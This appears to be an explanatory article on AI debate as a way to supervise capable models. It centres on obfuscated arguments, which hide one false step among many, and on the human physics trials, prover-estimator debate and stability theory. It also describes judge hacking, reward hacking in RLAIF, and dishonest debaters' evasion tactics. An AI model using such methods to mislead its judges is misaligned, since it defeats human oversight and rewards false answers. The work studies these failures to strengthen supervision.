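# Testing AI debate with deliberately obfuscated arguments: what the catch rate shows

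## What is AI debate, and why test it with arguments built to be wrong?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. Two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a judge, who decides which one won. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and knows less about the question than the debaters do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* and based it on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They wrote that whether this claim holds for a particular kind of question is an empirical matter.

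Experiments since then have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, showed them a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve with consultancy, a comparison condition in which a single adviser, who may be defending the wrong answer, argues unopposed. When weaker AI models were the judges, debate raised accuracy in some settings and lowered it in others. Even the human judges still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time after the debate, and we can infer little from this kind of average about how much less accurate they would be against a debater that had learned to win with bad arguments.

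### How the game works

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player who lets a false statement pass gives up reward. The debaters are not assigned sides and may both choose the same answer. We can still call a player defending the better answer the honest debater and a player defending a worse one the dishonest debater. These labels refer only to the answers, so a "dishonest" debater may believe everything it says.

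The 2018 proposal illustrates the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bali wins, even though nobody has compared the beaches or the weather. All the possible points and counterpoints form a huge branching tree, and the debate follows only one path through it. The hope is that this one path is enough to judge the answer. Alice wanted to win, so she would have used a better objection to Bali if she had known one. Her defeat is therefore evidence that the objections she didn't raise were no stronger.

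The same reasoning applies to a single long argument. In an argument tree, the top claim rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims, down to leaves small enough for the judge to assess. Irving and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. Alice states how many primes lie below some large number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob says which half, Alice splits that half and gives a new count, and Bob picks again. If the range contains a million numbers, about twenty rounds narrow it to one, and the judge can expose Alice's false total by checking only whether that number is prime.

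A dispute over software could narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer challenges one function, then one step inside that function, until the two systems disagree only about which version of a software library the live system runs. A judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

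Irving and colleagues also formalize debate using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They replace the judge with a fast procedure H that returns yes or no. With no opponent, a debater answering a question q must find a statement x for which H(q, x) returns yes. This covers NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. If an opponent can reply with any statement y, the answer is yes only if there is some x for which H returns yes for every y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Most theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

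The theorem assumes that debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and the prime-counting game shows why this matters. At each split, Bob has to know which half contains Alice's error. If the error sits in a single leaf and he can only guess at random, his chance of reaching it after twenty splits is about one in a million. He will almost always end up in a part of the tree where everything Alice says is true, and lose.

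### Why failures matter, and why they are hard to count

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. After training, the model can answer questions directly, without an opponent or judge, and it keeps the behaviour that the debates rewarded.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes such training at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses one model's verdicts as the reward for training another.) One copy of a model solves a mathematics problem, another copy criticises the solution, and a weaker judge model votes eight times. The solver's reward is the share of votes it wins, and the critic receives the rest. A wrong solution that wins six of the eight votes therefore earns 0.75, and training makes such solutions more common. In a comparison run with no critic, the reward kept rising while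 the share of correct final answers fell, which researchers call reward hacking. Adding the critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer.

A developer who relied on debate would need to know how often it fails. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the argument a company might make for using a debate-trained research agent internally. Three of the argument's four main claims concern the error rate: training brings it below some bound, it does not rise during use, and the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

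Nobody can directly measure the error rate of the debates that matter most, because they are about questions with no other source of truth. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments with human debaters, points out that debate is meant for such questions, since anyone who had another source of truth would train models on it directly. Without one, nobody can tell from the records whether the judge was persuaded by the truth or fooled by a lie.

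Experimenters usually get around this by holding debates on questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for that reason, and used the reference answers only for scoring, not in the debate training. Julian Michael's 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common design called sandwiching, which tests whether a non-expert judge can reach an expert's verdicts. In a version that is easy to run, the debaters have read a short story and the judge has not. To test how well debate deals with falsehood, experimenters also assign someone to argue for the wrong answers.

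In their one formal experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which handwritten digit an image showed. One player had to claim the true digit and the other a false one. Both saw the image, and each revealed three of its pixels to a judge program that saw nothing else. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, and it sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images after a debate. They reasoned that if an honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a model trained to play well will end up honest.

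The pixel experiment could come close to testing honesty against "any liar", because the program tried all nine false digits for each image and ran ten thousand simulated continuations before each move. Nobody can search English arguments that thoroughly, so an experiment on real questions tests only the lies that its liars happened to think of. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that an experimenter who picks debaters at random may find that honesty wins, and miss that more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully.

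### Three ways to keep score

Suppose an experimenter runs 200 debates in which one debater argues for an answer and the other attacks the argument. The argument is flawed and the answer is wrong in 100 debates, while the argument is sound and the answer is right in the other 100. The table gives invented counts for this example.

| Argument | Judge rejects it | Judge accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
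| Flawed, and someone identifies the wrong step | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Flawed, and nobody identifies the wrong step | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Sound | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The detection rate is how often the judge rules against a wrong answer defended with a flawed argument. Here it is 45 plus 35 out of 100, or 80%. The location rate is how often the opponent or the judge identifies the wrong step in a flawed argument, here 50%. The false alarm rate is how often the judge rejects a sound argument, here 30%.

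A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a judge who rejected every argument would detect every flaw. False alarms also do harm in training by penalizing true answers. In formats where each debater defends a different answer and the judge must choose between them, rejecting the sound argument and accepting the flawed one are the same mistake.

A judge's verdict doesn't reliably show whether anyone found the error in an argument. In five of the invented debates, somebody pointed to the error and the judge accepted the argument anyway. In 35, the judge reached the right verdict although nobody had found the error, perhaps out of a general distrust of long arguments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* that most experiments on AI oversight have scored only the verdict. Their collection of expert-annotated solutions lets researchers score both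 whether a model calls a solution flawed and whether it finds the same error as the expert. One part of the collection consists entirely of arguments that judge a piece of code correctly but give a wrong account of its errors. Recchia and colleagues doubt that success in reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons will carry over to harder problems. Their doubt seems fair, because a judge who rejects bad arguments over an irrelevant feature has no protection against a bad argument that lacks it.

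### Who made the flaw, and who knows where it is

A planted flaw is an error whose position is known to the person or model that inserted it. Experts wrote flawed solutions to difficult science questions for part of *FindTheFlaws*, for example, so experimenters can score location by comparing a model's complaint with the expert's record. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which some step is wrong but neither debater can tell which. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that people debating physics questions could often build such arguments. The honest debater then knows that the conclusion is false but can say little more, like Bob when he cannot tell the two halves of the range apart. A debate format may score high on both detection and location for planted flaws and still be unable to handle obfuscated arguments.

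The adversaries also differ. A red-teamer is a person or model told to make the debate reach the wrong verdict, so that researchers can measure the debate's weaknesses. Red-teamers start with some idea of what an effective bad argument looks like. A trained debater is a model that learned to argue by being rewarded for winning debates, with no instruction about what kind of flaw to use. Training reinforces whatever wins, including moves that involve no subtle error.

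In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, before they limited the length of criticisms, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. This is judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses rather than by having the better case. The judge was rejecting nearly every solution, including correct ones, so the detection rate would have looked excellent. Testing with carefully crafted physics fallacies would not have exposed the problem unless someone had also counted how often the judge rejected correct solutions.

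Obfuscated arguments may be a different case. Geoffrey Irving, first author on the 2018 proposal, told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that they had emerged as a winning strategy in the human physics trials and that the problem still lacks a good solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer from the same trials that obfuscation is "a likely attractor state in some settings", meaning a strategy that debaters would tend to drift towards. But the dishonest players in those trials were red-teamers, people whom the experimenters had asked to defend a wrong answer, so the inference is from what people devised on request to what a machine would learn from reward. If the flaws that red-teamers craft do not predict the flaws that trained debaters find, a debate format could catch nearly every crafted argument and still reward false answers in training.

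## How can an argument be wrong when every step survives a check?

An argument can be wrong even though every step anyone checks is right, if it has a great many steps and nobody knows which are flawed. Barnes and Christiano describe an obfuscated argument as one that is invalid because of a small number of flawed steps, is too large for an unguided search to be likely to find any of them, and has flaws that neither debater can locate, although both know the conclusion is false. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

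Barnes and Christiano could find no reliable difference between arguments of this sort and honest ones that would let judges distrust only the dishonest ones. An honest argument for a true conclusion may also be very long and depend on so many steps that a few errors would invalidate it. The dishonest debater can then claim that there must be errors somewhere but that it can't say where. Whether the argument is honest or not, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doubts, with no error that either can point to. Any step the judge checks will be right if the argument is honest, and almost always right if it isn't.

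The honest debater could still win by showing that the opponent would have found an error if there were one. The opponent's failure to find one would then count as evidence, as it did when Alice had no answer about Bali. Barnes and Christiano therefore add the condition that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found an error. The claim may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true, or may know it only from experience. For example, an experienced physicist may feel that one way of setting up a question will get messy, but have no argument for this that a layperson could follow.

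Experience also explains why honest arguments get so long. Experts reach an answer quickly because they have concepts that the judge lacks. To justify the answer, they must explain those concepts, and the resulting argument may look nothing like the reasoning that convinced them. So a judge can't treat a long or roundabout argument as a sign of dishonesty.

### Hiding one false leaf among a thousand

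Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how to build an obfuscated argument. Suppose the dishonest debater must defend a false claim F. It picks another claim, A, which both debaters think has an even chance of being true. It then asserts A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"), which together imply F. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false if A is true, and true if A is false. Exactly one of the two assertions is therefore false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing whether A is true.

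The dishonest debater now splits each assertion again, using two more claims, B and C, that each have even odds of being true. It supports A by asserting B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. It supports A ⇒ F by asserting C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). These four statements are the leaves. The table shows which of them is false in each case.

| | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
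|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |
| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | **false** | true | true |

If A is true, both leaves that support it are true, because an "if" statement with a true conclusion cannot be false. The error must then lie under A ⇒ F, which is false. If C is also true, the leaf C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is false, because its premise is true and its conclusion is false. The leaf beside it has a false premise, so it is true. If C is false, the first leaf is true and the second is false. If A is false, A ⇒ F and both of its leaves are true, so the false leaf is under A, and which one it is depends on B in the same way. As long as A, B and C are independent of one another, each of the four leaves has a one in four chance of being the false one.

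The second split keeps the tree at one error, however many times the debater splits a claim. A true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. The simpler pair, B and B ⇒ A, would also imply A, but if A were true and B false, that pair would put a false leaf under a true claim and add a second error to the tree.

After d rounds of splitting, the tree has 2^d leaves. At depth 10 that is 1,024, and an honest debater who picks a branch at random each time reaches the false leaf with probability 1/1,024. For a 95% chance of finding it, someone has to check about 973 different leaves. Without a record of the leaves already checked, the same chance takes nearly 3,070 debates, so reading the whole argument would be quicker.

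The example shows how to spread one error thinly, but it isn't a realistic debate. Its leaves are no easier to judge than A itself, and a judge who could look up A would know which half of the tree to search. For arguments in ordinary language, Barnes and Christiano give a looser recipe. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and assuming it should help the case substantially. The debater argues for the subclaim, then repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected a set of false premises from which almost anything follows. Barnes and Christiano believed this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

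### Two examples with numbers

The prime-counting game has the same weakness if the players cannot count exactly. In *Writeup*, a 2020 account of OpenAI's early human debates, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues imagine two debaters who can count certain numbers exactly in short ranges but can only estimate the count roughly in most longer ones. They do know the true total for the full range. The dishonest debater claims a total that is too high by k. It estimates the count for each half, finds that the two estimates fall short of its false total by about k, and adds half of the shortfall to each. Each half is now too high by about k/2 on average. The honest debater has only the same rough estimates, so it has to choose a half at random, and the dishonest debater repeats the trick.

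Suppose k is 8 and the range has to be halved ten times before anyone can count it exactly. The expected excess is 4 after one split, 1 after three, and 1/128 after ten, so the dishonest debater's final claim about the remaining numbers is very probably correct. In effect, the argument starts with about k errors, and each random choice excludes, on average, half of the errors that remain. If the number of splits is well above log₂ k, the honest debater will probably find none of them.

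Barnes and Christiano's other example concerns RSA-2048, a published number of more than 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has smaller factors, and offers such a test with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and asserts that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but if it could reliably tell which, it could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest debater's proof must be wrong, but that it doesn't know which.

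Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat a debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof is much easier than factoring, so failing to find an error is evidence that the proof is correct, whereas failing to find a factor is not evidence that none exists. They worry about practical cases where the difference is less obvious, and note that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

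### What remains when debaters have limits

None of this affects the 2018 guarantee, because debaters with unlimited computing power can work out every leaf. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption and shows how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation. Bob points to one operation whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs, and the judge reads only Bob's pointer, the two inputs and the result. For a computation with a million operations, this comes to about 23 bits. The paper proves that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the amount the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the size of the question. The judge can read so little only because Bob can find the faulty operation.

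Barnes and Christiano extended the original guarantee by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later moves. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this expands the set of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. If they can do only a moderate amount of computing, the set shrinks to MA, the class of problems whose proofs are short enough to write out in full and easy enough for a fast randomized procedure to check. We can then trust roughly those conclusions that the debaters could have justified from beginning to end, so we can no longer hope to judge a huge argument by following one path through it.

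Doubly-efficient debate works within this limit. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, gives the example of reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice writes out the whole review in steps that a human could judge, including whether each study has a clear methodological flaw. Bob points to one step that Alice got wrong, such as passing a flawed study, and the judge checks only that step. The honest player needs little more computation than the review took, even against an opponent who uses far more, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the review is. Alice cannot obfuscate because Bob can check every step of her review.

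A model may have learned a shortcut from its training data, and writing out the same reasoning in steps a human can follow could take as much text as the training data. Alice could shorten the argument by stating results that only an AI system can judge and expanding only the one Bob disputes. But this also lets her state many results that neither player can check, including one that is false, which recreates the original problem.

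The post considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two primes he chose and asks a copy of Alice, with no memory of the debate, about the factors of the product. He knows the answer, so if she gets it wrong, he can show that she did. For this to work in general, Bob must be able to make questions that he can answer and that Alice cannot tell apart from the real ones. The post gives a counterexample based on proof-of-work puzzles, which use a scrambling function that is easy to run forwards and hard to reverse. Making one of these puzzles together with its solution is computationally hard.

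### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to keep the short, branching debate and remove the advantage of obfuscation. In their format, published in 2025 and revised in July 2026, Bob states how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the error, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are inaccurate.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
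2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false among them.
3. Alice chooses one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. They repeat the second and third steps on that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can settle directly.

Alice's reward in each round depends on whether Bob contradicts himself. His new probabilities for the subclaims imply a probability for the claim above them. If this differs from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference, and if it differs in the other direction, she loses. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new probabilities. Alice also gets a small reward at the start for agreeing with Bob's initial estimate. The game is again zero-sum.

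The logic example shows why obfuscation no longer helps. Alice claims F, which both players know to be false, so Bob gives it a probability of zero. She asserts A and A ⇒ F. Bob says there is a 50% chance that only A is true and a 50% chance that only A ⇒ F is true. This leaves no chance that both are true, which is consistent with the zero he gave F. Alice continues with A and splits it into its two leaves. Bob says there is a 50% chance that both leaves are true and a 25% chance for each that it is the only false one, which matches the 50% he gave A.

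Now suppose Alice pursues the leaf B ⇒ A, which is 75% likely to be true by Bob's figures. If she says this figure is too low, she gains 0.25 when the leaf is true and loses 0.75 when it is false, so her average gain is zero. Saying the figure is too high does no better, so Bob can keep her from gaining on average without knowing which leaf is false.

An honest Alice with a true claim is in a better position. If Bob gives the claim too low a probability, she says so. He must then either understate the probability of at least one subclaim, which she pursues next, or return to honest figures and contradict himself. If he keeps lying to the end, the judge's answer exposes him. The stakes rise each round, so what she gains when he is caught outweighs everything she lost earlier.

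### The stability assumption

Bob has one way to escape an honest Alice, which is to spread his lie across many subclaims. Suppose her claim rests on 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary. Bob says that exactly one is false but he doesn't know which. This denies her claim completely, yet it gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, which is only one percentage point too low, so Alice can win very little by pursuing any one of them.

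Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 60 out of 90 studies do. To deny the majority, Bob has to say that at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. Even if he spreads his doubts evenly, he can give each study at most a 75% chance of being right. This time he is 25 points off, which Alice can exploit.

Stability measures this difference. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can overturn the conclusion with probability at most ρ times ε. The drug argument has ρ = 4, because errors of one quarter are just enough to overturn it for certain. The argument with 100 necessary parts has ρ = 100. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. The 2026 revision corrects that error.

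The theorem guarantees that if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable at each of d levels, honesty earns her an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. It also limits what she can earn by lying. For any strategy she adopts, Bob has one that keeps her average reward to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a margin that shrinks as he uses more computing power. If she lies on a tenth of the questions, she therefore earns about a tenth less than if she were honest. If training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob finds the best reply to it, she will answer nearly all questions correctly.

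The limit on lying holds even for unstable arguments, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making her argument unstable. But an honest Alice also loses if her only arguments are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

The theorem is also hard to use in practice. The bound on Bob's computing grows roughly as 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims in each split, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. More seriously, the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure it uses to construct him needs the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. An early attempt to train language models to play this game failed.

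Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most theory of debate leaves a gap, because a winning strategy may exist without training being able to find it. They study debaters who have to learn from the verdicts how the judge decides. In some of their cases, a learner that would make at most ten mistakes under a perfect judge makes at least on the order of ten mistakes for every verdict the judge gets wrong. A low rate of judging errors can therefore produce a much higher rate of wrong answers.

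### Does this settle the problem?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the result from *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum, and Beth Barnes replied in the comments. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau asked why, given that the new protocol stops a dishonest debater from benefiting. Barnes answered that she had always seen the difficulty as getting true answers accepted, since anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem in the 2020 post was how to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same, and she didn't think the protocol solved the examples given there.

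Barnes seems to be right about this. The theorem shows that obfuscation need not be a winning strategy, which is real progress for training, where the fear is that false answers will be rewarded. It does not help with a true answer that has only a fragile argument behind it. How much that matters depends on how common such answers are, and nobody in the exchange claimed to know. When Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument, Barnes said that the stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She had also mentioned translation learned without parallel texts, where a model might know the right answer but have no compact, stable argument for it.

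She was also less certain than in 2020 about her general recipe for constructing obfuscated arguments, and thought it plausible that it fails under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. The honest players in the human trials may also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable cases from independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, because a majority vote can be right despite some errors. They left open how often such evidence can be found in practice, and whether a human judge can tell that three pieces of evidence are independent.

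Later theory suggests that cleverer rules won't remove the stability requirement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob can then show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, and she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support some claim, when there is no majority. At least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so a random pick finds one about a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 of the 99 support it, a single wrong paper may be enough to reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules he can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, without checking any papers.

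In this protocol, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d in each run. Three levels of arguments like the one with 66 papers would contain nearly a million leaves. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the chance of a catch is still at least 1 in 64 per run, and about 190 runs give a 95% chance of at least one catch. Unlike prover-estimator debate, the protocol gives this guarantee for each individual question, not only on average. Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

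Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can consult but not look inside. For example, a tree might have ten levels in which every claim needs both of its subclaims, as in the logic example, but leaves that are unrelated questions. Then ρ is 2 and ρ^d is 1,024, the same as the number of leaves. To be right 95% of the time, a checker must examine at least 922 leaves, even if it can see the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help. A similar condition appears in methods that use a single AI system and no opponent. One of the two settings covered by *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) requires that a small fraction of wrong answers not change the result.

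### What a tester should probe

In tests of debate that use flawed arguments, the detection rate depends on the number of errors as well as how well they are hidden. Checking ten leaves at random finds at least one error about 94% of the time if a quarter of the leaves are false, but only about 1% of the time if one leaf in 1,024 is false. An experimenter who used only arguments with many false leaves could therefore report an excellent detection rate for a debate format that almost always misses a single false one. The most informative tests use arguments in which a tiny change to the leaves changes the conclusion.

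A tester could vary this directly by defending the same conclusion with a comfortable majority of the evidence, then with a bare majority, then with an argument that fails if any single step is wrong. Each flawed version needs a sound counterpart that is equally fragile. Prover-estimator debate and its successor are designed to give up on fragile arguments whether they are true or false, so they could score close to 100% on a test that contained only flawed ones. The false alarm rate would measure how often they also reject sound arguments.

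The tester also has to consider who knows where the flaw is. One commenter on the 2025 post asked what happens when Alice knows and Bob does not. Geoffrey Irving replied that the theory assumes two players with similar abilities and access to the same knowledge, and that a much stronger Alice could steer through an argument in ways Bob could not defend against. A red-teamer who planted an error has this kind of advantage, because she can lead the debate away from it. Giving the argument to another debater who hasn't been told where the error is would come closer to the case Barnes and Christiano described, though a capable opponent might still find the error through ordinary expertise.

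Irving hoped to see datasets built to probe obfuscated arguments, because he thought the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes wanted better-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also thought experiments should meet a stricter standard of success and test whether debate reaches the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

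## What did the human trials on physics questions do and find?

In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving tested debate at OpenAI with people in every role. Debaters who understood physics represented capable AI systems, and judges without that knowledge represented the people supervising them. Barnes and colleagues compared supervising such systems to paying a physicist based on how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. If debate rules could get human experts to answer honestly, similar rules might work for AI systems.

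The team held debates, and when the dishonest side did well, they tried to identify the tactic, wrote a rule against it and started again. If a set of rules held up, they planned to test it with harder questions, outside red-teamers and perhaps a bounty. They hoped to end up with either rules that survived the most devious players they could find or a clear problem that explained why debate fails on some questions. They ended up with the second, which was the problem of obfuscated arguments.

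### Questions and players

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level will fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

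The researchers had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full. They preferred physics because it made judges deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, and a method for supervising advanced AI would have to work in that situation.

The team struggled to find good questions. For one about slinkies, videos showed what happens, but none of them could find a convincing explanation of why. While building the dishonest arguments for several others, they realised that the wording allowed a reasonable case for the supposedly wrong answer. By late 2020 they had added a "question-definer", someone who knew about as much physics as a judge and explained the wording to the debaters without seeing the debate or the correct answer.

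The researchers also looked for the easiest questions on which debate should have worked but didn't, since these showed most clearly what was going wrong. This was a sensible way to improve the rules, but a win rate from these questions would probably have exaggerated how often debate fails on ordinary ones.

### Why the team dropped its baselines

Under the original, more conventional plan, debaters would take turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, would judge the transcripts. The team would then compare the judges' accuracy after reading a debate with two baselines, their accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer. The second baseline is close to what later researchers call consultancy.

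The workers tended to rush. The team then switched to better judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even with very smart and motivated people who spent about an hour on each. Barnes and colleagues concluded that the format was nowhere near good enough to make a careful comparison useful. They wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, so they set the 90% target and added that players and experimenters should feel dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage.

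A target like this is much quicker to test. If judges really were right 90% of the time, three or more wrong verdicts in ten debates would occur only about 7% of the time, so researchers can soon spot a bad format. The drawback was that the trials produced very few numbers. Without a baseline and a fixed set of rules, nobody could later work out how much any one rule had helped.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano still had trouble with judges. They found that workers recruited through Positly, a service for finding research participants, judged poorly, at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The team therefore wrote a screening test that accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. They included the physics quiz so that the debate questions would still be hard for the judges.

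### Rules against evasion, ambiguity and stalling

Dishonest players in the free-text debates did well by being evasive. In one debate about floating ice, the honest player asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest player asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Players often repeated the most persuasive part of their case in slightly different words. A dishonest player could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that framework, leaving the honest player to object from outside it.

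More attentive judges would not have solved this. In an April 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes described two physicists who each say there is a flaw in the other's argument. Someone who doesn't know the field can't tell which complaint to pursue, however closely they read, so the rules have to make use of what the debaters know.

The team responded with structured recursion. In each round, both players simultaneously made an argument of two to four claims, limited to 250 characters in total, and then raised objections to each other's argument. A player could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the topic of the next round, and the team let the dishonest player choose which one, to be cautious. Whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate.

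Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a small debate about counting primes. A false claim that there are nine primes up to 20 narrows to a dispute over whether there are two primes "between 5 and 10" or only one. There are two if the range includes 5 and one if it doesn't, so a dishonest player could switch between these meanings depending on which part of the argument was under attack. The same kind of switching kept happening in the physics debates, where it was much harder to spot.

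One dishonest argument was that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. This argument switches between two meanings of "the iceberg". The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water need not spill, because the trapped air had been displacing water too. An increase in the combined displacement of the ice and air would make the water spill, but that displacement doesn't increase. The honest player had to explain this switch in very few characters to a judge who didn't know the physics, and often failed.

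The team added cross-examination to stop this. The honest player can question an earlier copy of the opponent, which doesn't know which part of the argument has since been attacked. If the copy replies that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest player attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it replies that the air counts too, the honest player attacks the claim that displacement increases. The honest player can ask about ten times and show the judge whichever reply is most useful, so inconsistent replies are also risky for the opponent.

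Human debaters can't be copied, so the team needed substitutes for copies. One was for players to agree in good faith to return to an earlier round whenever a reply surprised the questioner. Another was to have a teammate answer in the debater's place after seeing the debate only up to the disputed statement. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, and Barnes told AXRP that she thought the team had fixed the ambiguity problem. They gave no figures for how often judges reached the right verdict with and without cross-examination.

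Recursion also made stalling possible. If the rules picked at random which player chose the next topic, a dishonest player could return to the same question whenever they were picked, and the debate might never reach anything a judge could assess. If debates kept ending in draws, they would be useless for training. The team therefore deducted a small part of a player's score for choosing the next topic. If only one player was willing to accept the deduction, that player chose, and if neither was, the debate ended.

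Suppose a win earns one point and each choice deducts 0.05. An honest player who knows where the error is might reach it in ten choices and finish half a point ahead. A dishonest player attacking a sound argument would lose half a point over the same ten choices and find nothing. But the deductions also penalise an honest player who knows only that there is an error somewhere. In a tree with 1,024 leaves, one of them false, ten random choices would lose her half a point for about one chance in a thousand of winning. She would do better to stop, and the debate would end with the false argument unrefuted.

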